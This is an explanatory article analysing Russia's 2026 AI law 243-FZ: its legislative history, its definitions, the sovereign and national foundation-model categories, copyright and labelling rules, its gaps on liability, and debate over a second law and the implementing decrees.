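Companies and business associations objected to the cost and to the risk of losing access to advanced technology. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, an advisory body, found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

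The government then removed or weakened much of the draft:

- It dropped a ban on cross-border AI solutions and the category of "trusted models".
- It dropped the rules that divided liability among the participants.
- It dropped the rules on copyright in works created by AI.
- It turned the labelling of AI-generated content from an obligation into an option.
- It limited the law to large foundation models, where the draft had covered the whole AI market, as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) points out.

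The government introduced the shorter bill on 25 June under a new title that describes it well, "On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies". The Duma passed it at first reading on 7 July and at second and third reading the next day, 13 days after its introduction. The average bill in that Duma took about half a year, according to Valentin Malykh, who heads large language model development at the company MWS AI.

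BFM.ru reported that Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the IT group InfoWatch, called the law rushed and said experts' opinions had been ignored. The government had consulted on the March draft, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, reported that the government reworked the text to take account of proposals from business. But anyone who had prepared comments on liability or trusted models in the spring had less than two weeks to respond to a bill that covered neither subject.

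Twenty-nine days before the vote, Nemkin had predicted only that work on such a law would begin in 2026. Either he was being careful or he did not know how close the government was to introducing its bill.

The State Duma's notice of the vote gives no count and quotes only the chamber's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, so it doesn't show how Nemkin voted or whether he spoke in the debate. He very probably supported the law, since he defended it in the press a day later. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), he said that "we deliberately did not overload it" with excessive norms and details for particular sectors. He called the law a solid basis for developing regulation flexibly as new technologies and problems appeared. He also said it was essential not to lose the global technological race, and that support for Russian developers was a matter of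 digital sovereignty.

This makes the gaps in the law sound more planned than they were. The government had included liability and mandatory labelling in its draft, then removed them after others objected. Nemkin's "we" may refer only to the Duma's work on the final bill, in which case he is right that deputies chose not to restore those provisions. His praise is also a little hard to reconcile with his June interview, where his main worry was that AI lacked full legal regulation. A framework law can be a step towards full regulation, but this one leaves most of the rules still to be written.

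The Federation Council, the upper house, approved the law on 17 July. Putin signed it, and the text appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July. The general provisions took effect on 1 September, but according to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the rules on labelling, training data, notices to users and developers' duties do not start until 1 March 2027.

### What Law 243-FZ contains

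The law defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, achieve results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual work. These functions include improving its own functioning, becoming more accurate by analysing new data, and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. The Moskva news agency published this wording after the vote. The version that passed at first reading used only the term "self-learning". The definition resembles the one in the 2020 law on Moscow's AI experiment, but it now applies permanently and nationwide.

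Few of the law's rules depend on that definition. Most apply to large foundation models. To qualify, a model must perform intellectual tasks at a human level or above, learn from data, serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks and have at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko, YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all qualify.

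The parameter threshold excludes few of the models that companies use for general work, since Denuo estimates that the smallest of these have about three billion parameters. The requirement to handle many tasks excludes far more. Denuo lists computer vision, traditional machine learning and recommendation systems among the technologies the law does not cover. It probably does not cover software that only sorts job applications either, although the EU treats such software as high-risk. Other federal laws and presidential acts can also set special rules for large foundation models in defence, policing, public administration and several other fields.

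Within this group, the law creates two privileged categories, sovereign and national models. For both, the developer must be a Russian company in which the Russian state, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality controls more than half the votes. The model must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. It must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure the government has not yet set.

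A sovereign model has to be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components if they have an open-source licence, so a Russian company can build one on Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported from the upper house that Roman Kuznetsov of the digital ministry cited YandexGPT as an example of a national model and GigaChat as a sovereign one.

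Developers of either kind get easier access to data and can receive state support, which may include money, property, guarantees and information. The law does not set the amounts. Anton Tkachev, then first deputy chair of the Duma's information policy committee, told Vesti on 11 July that he expected developers to get at least the tax breaks on VAT, profit tax and social contributions that IT companies already had.

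Developers may also train sovereign and national models on copyright-protected works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. They cannot bypass a paywall, but they can use an illustrator's open portfolio without asking. Denuo assumes that such use will be free because the law does not mention payment. If the portfolio contains personal data, developers must still comply with the personal data law. Nikolai Zhuravlev, a deputy speaker of the upper house, wanted to return to copyright at the next stage so that innovation would not infringe authors' rights.

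The government may also decide where only sovereign or national models can operate. The bill's explanatory note mentions state information systems, but the final list could be longer. Models already working in a reserved area on 1 March 2027 can stay until 1 September 2032 if the data remains in Russia. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, told Vesti in September that the law introduced no bans. The law itself contains none, but a decree reserving hospitals for Russian models would ban foreign ones there.

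### Nemkin's requests, point by point

| What Nemkin wanted | What the law provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definitions and principles | Definitions of AI, large foundation models and related terms, with general principles | Met |
| Measures against fraud and deepfakes | Tools for optional labels on audio and visual content; no specific measure against fraud | Partly met |
| Rules on responsibility for content | A general statement of liability without penalties or a division of blame | Left for later |
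| Protection of children | A values check for models that seek sovereign or national status | Left for later |
| Strong domestic models | Two privileged categories, with support that the government still has to specify | Partly met |
| Human control over autonomous agents | No specific rules | Left for later |

The law includes definitions, as Nemkin asked, though perhaps not the ones that would help most. It defines a model's developer, but Pepeliaev Group notes that the final version covers a much narrower range of participants than the March draft. A ministry handing out support can now use the law to determine what counts as a large foundation model, but the law is less helpful to a court dealing with a false accusation by a chatbot.

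The law's labelling rules differ widely from Nemkin's 2024 proposal that Russian services label every text automatically. The law covers audio and visual material but not text, and users decide whether to add a label. Owners of large foundation models must make labelling technically possible. So must platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day, if people use them to run personal pages and share information.

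An optional label does almost nothing to stop fraud, because criminals will not add one. The rule may also not cover many deepfake tools, since a program that only swaps faces does not handle many different tasks. When the Duma passed the law, Rossiyskaya Gazeta listed tools for protecting Russians from deepfakes among the law's important changes. In the same article, Grigorenko said the government was still working on measures to stop deepfake fraud.

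Responsibility is the most serious omission because, of the items on Nemkin's list, it offered the best case for a general law. SL Legal notes that those who develop, deploy or use large foundation models will be liable for breaking the law, but that the authorities have not yet set any penalties. This liability also concerns breaches of the law, not damage from a wrong answer. Roman Mezentsev, an independent expert on IT and banking technology, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the industry needed to know who is liable when a model hallucinates: the user, the company that deployed it or the developer. He also wanted people to have a right to demand human review of an algorithm's decision, such as the rejection of a loan application by a bank's software.

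The law requires providers of large foundation models to tell users who owns the rights to the output, but it doesn't settle who counts as the author.

The values check addresses Nemkin's worry that foreign models shape how children see the world, but it applies only to developers that want the state's approval. ChatGPT does not need to pass it, and the law does not forbid children or anyone else to use foreign models. A national model built on an open foreign one could also produce the images Nemkin complained about if the government does not check it closely. The summaries by SL Legal, Denuo and Pepeliaev Group mention no rule specifically about children.

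The law's main purpose was to support domestic models, a goal Nemkin shares with the government. It only partly meets his request because developers still don't know what support they will receive. Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, write operating rules and keep technical documentation, while the law places no such duties on developers of other large foundation models. As an odd side effect, the foreign models that Nemkin trusts least face the lightest requirements. The duties are easier to defend as conditions for state support than as a way of reducing risk.

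Nemkin made his comments on agents in September, two months after the vote, so the law could not have taken them into account. Some of its duties could still help. The operating rules for a sovereign or national model must set out restrictions on its use and a procedure for taking it out of service. But the danger Nemkin described arises when someone gives an agent access to real systems. The company that deploys the agent often does this, while the law's security duties apply to the developer.

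### Does Russia need a second AI law?

Alexander Babakov proposed defining general terms first and adding sector rules later, so he assumed from the start that one law would not be enough. Ferra.ru reports that he also wanted future rules to define AI's role in dealings between people and machines, with human interests as the priority. His plan is sensible for hospitals and banks, which already have regulators and rules. It works less well for problems that appear in every sector, such as who pays for a chatbot's mistake. Under separate sector rules, the answer could differ between a patient and a borrower for no good reason.

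Tkachev, of the New People party, sees less need for new legislation on corporate use of AI. After the law was signed, he told the Moskva news agency that such use did not require a separate law and that ethical limits were enough. He was commenting on the case of a manager at a Moscow engineering company who uploaded internal documents to DeepSeek. The company dismissed her for disclosing trade secrets, and a court refused to reinstate her. Tkachev called the upload a matter of corporate hygiene, no different from sending confidential files through a social network.

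He is right about that case, and the court decided it without an AI law. But the company was protecting itself from its own employee. Ethical limits are much less reassuring when the company's use of AI harms someone else, such as a job applicant whom its software rejects by mistake. The applicant may not know that the company used AI, and the company has little reason to tell her.

An expert draft law published in October, "On the Safe Use of AI Systems", addresses that kind of problem. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Закон для нейросети* (2026), the draft would place additional requirements on the makers and operators of AI systems, divide responsibility for the systems' errors, and create a register of trusted systems. People could refuse to deal with a neural network in certain cases and demand human review of significant decisions. The draft brings back trusted systems and liability,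 which the government had dropped before June. It is not a government bill, and Nemkin is not known to have commented on it.

Most of the industry figures Rossiyskaya Gazeta interviewed were wary of detailed rules. Malykh said that new frontier models now appeared every week, compared with about every ten days in 2025, far faster than the Duma can legislate. Sergei Karpovich of the IT group T1 preferred a law that sets principles and divides responsibility, with technical requirements in decrees that are easier to update. He warned that approving every new version of a model would take a lot of resources without guaranteeing that the model made no errors. These people work for companies that would have to comply, so their caution is unsurprising, but the objection to approving every update is a good one. If models change weekly, inspectors would often approve a version that the developer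 had already replaced.

Denis Astafyev, founder of the financial platform SharesPro, suggested basing the requirements on how AI is used. He wanted monitoring, records of failures and repeat checks after major changes for AI in medicine, but thought the same procedures would only add costs for a greeting-card generator. He also said that people and companies remain responsible when a neural network makes a decision, but that it would be wrong to blame the developer for every error.

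These positions are closer than they look. Karpovich prefers a framework that divides responsibility, which Law 243-FZ does not do, and Astafyev wants people to be able to check results and stop mistakes. Neither idea requires the state to approve each model. A short second law on liability and human review could therefore adopt the most useful parts of the expert draft without its register, which would be harder to keep up to date.

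### The six decrees

Law 243-FZ leaves the government to decide how a model obtains sovereign or national status, how officials check its values, which areas to reserve for such models and what support their developers receive. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first decrees in autumn 2026. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that officials and technology companies discussed proposals for the decrees in early August at Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation, including what happens when a developer updates a model. By then the government had also published a draft resolution to make the digital ministry the main AI regulator. In October, six weeks after the law's first provisions took effect, the ministry said it was preparing six decrees.

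The more important date is 1 March 2027, because no model can obtain status if the procedure for granting it is not ready by then. The security duties would then apply to nobody, and no developer could safely rely on the copyright exception. The labelling rules would be less affected, because they do not depend on a model's status.

In July, Andrei Klishas, who chairs the upper house's committee on constitutional legislation, asked how the decrees would avoid creating excessive barriers. Grigorenko answered that the government would move in "small steps" and that technology comes before rules. Volodin has promised closer supervision, saying on the day of the vote that the Duma would have to return to the law's main provisions before the end of 2026.
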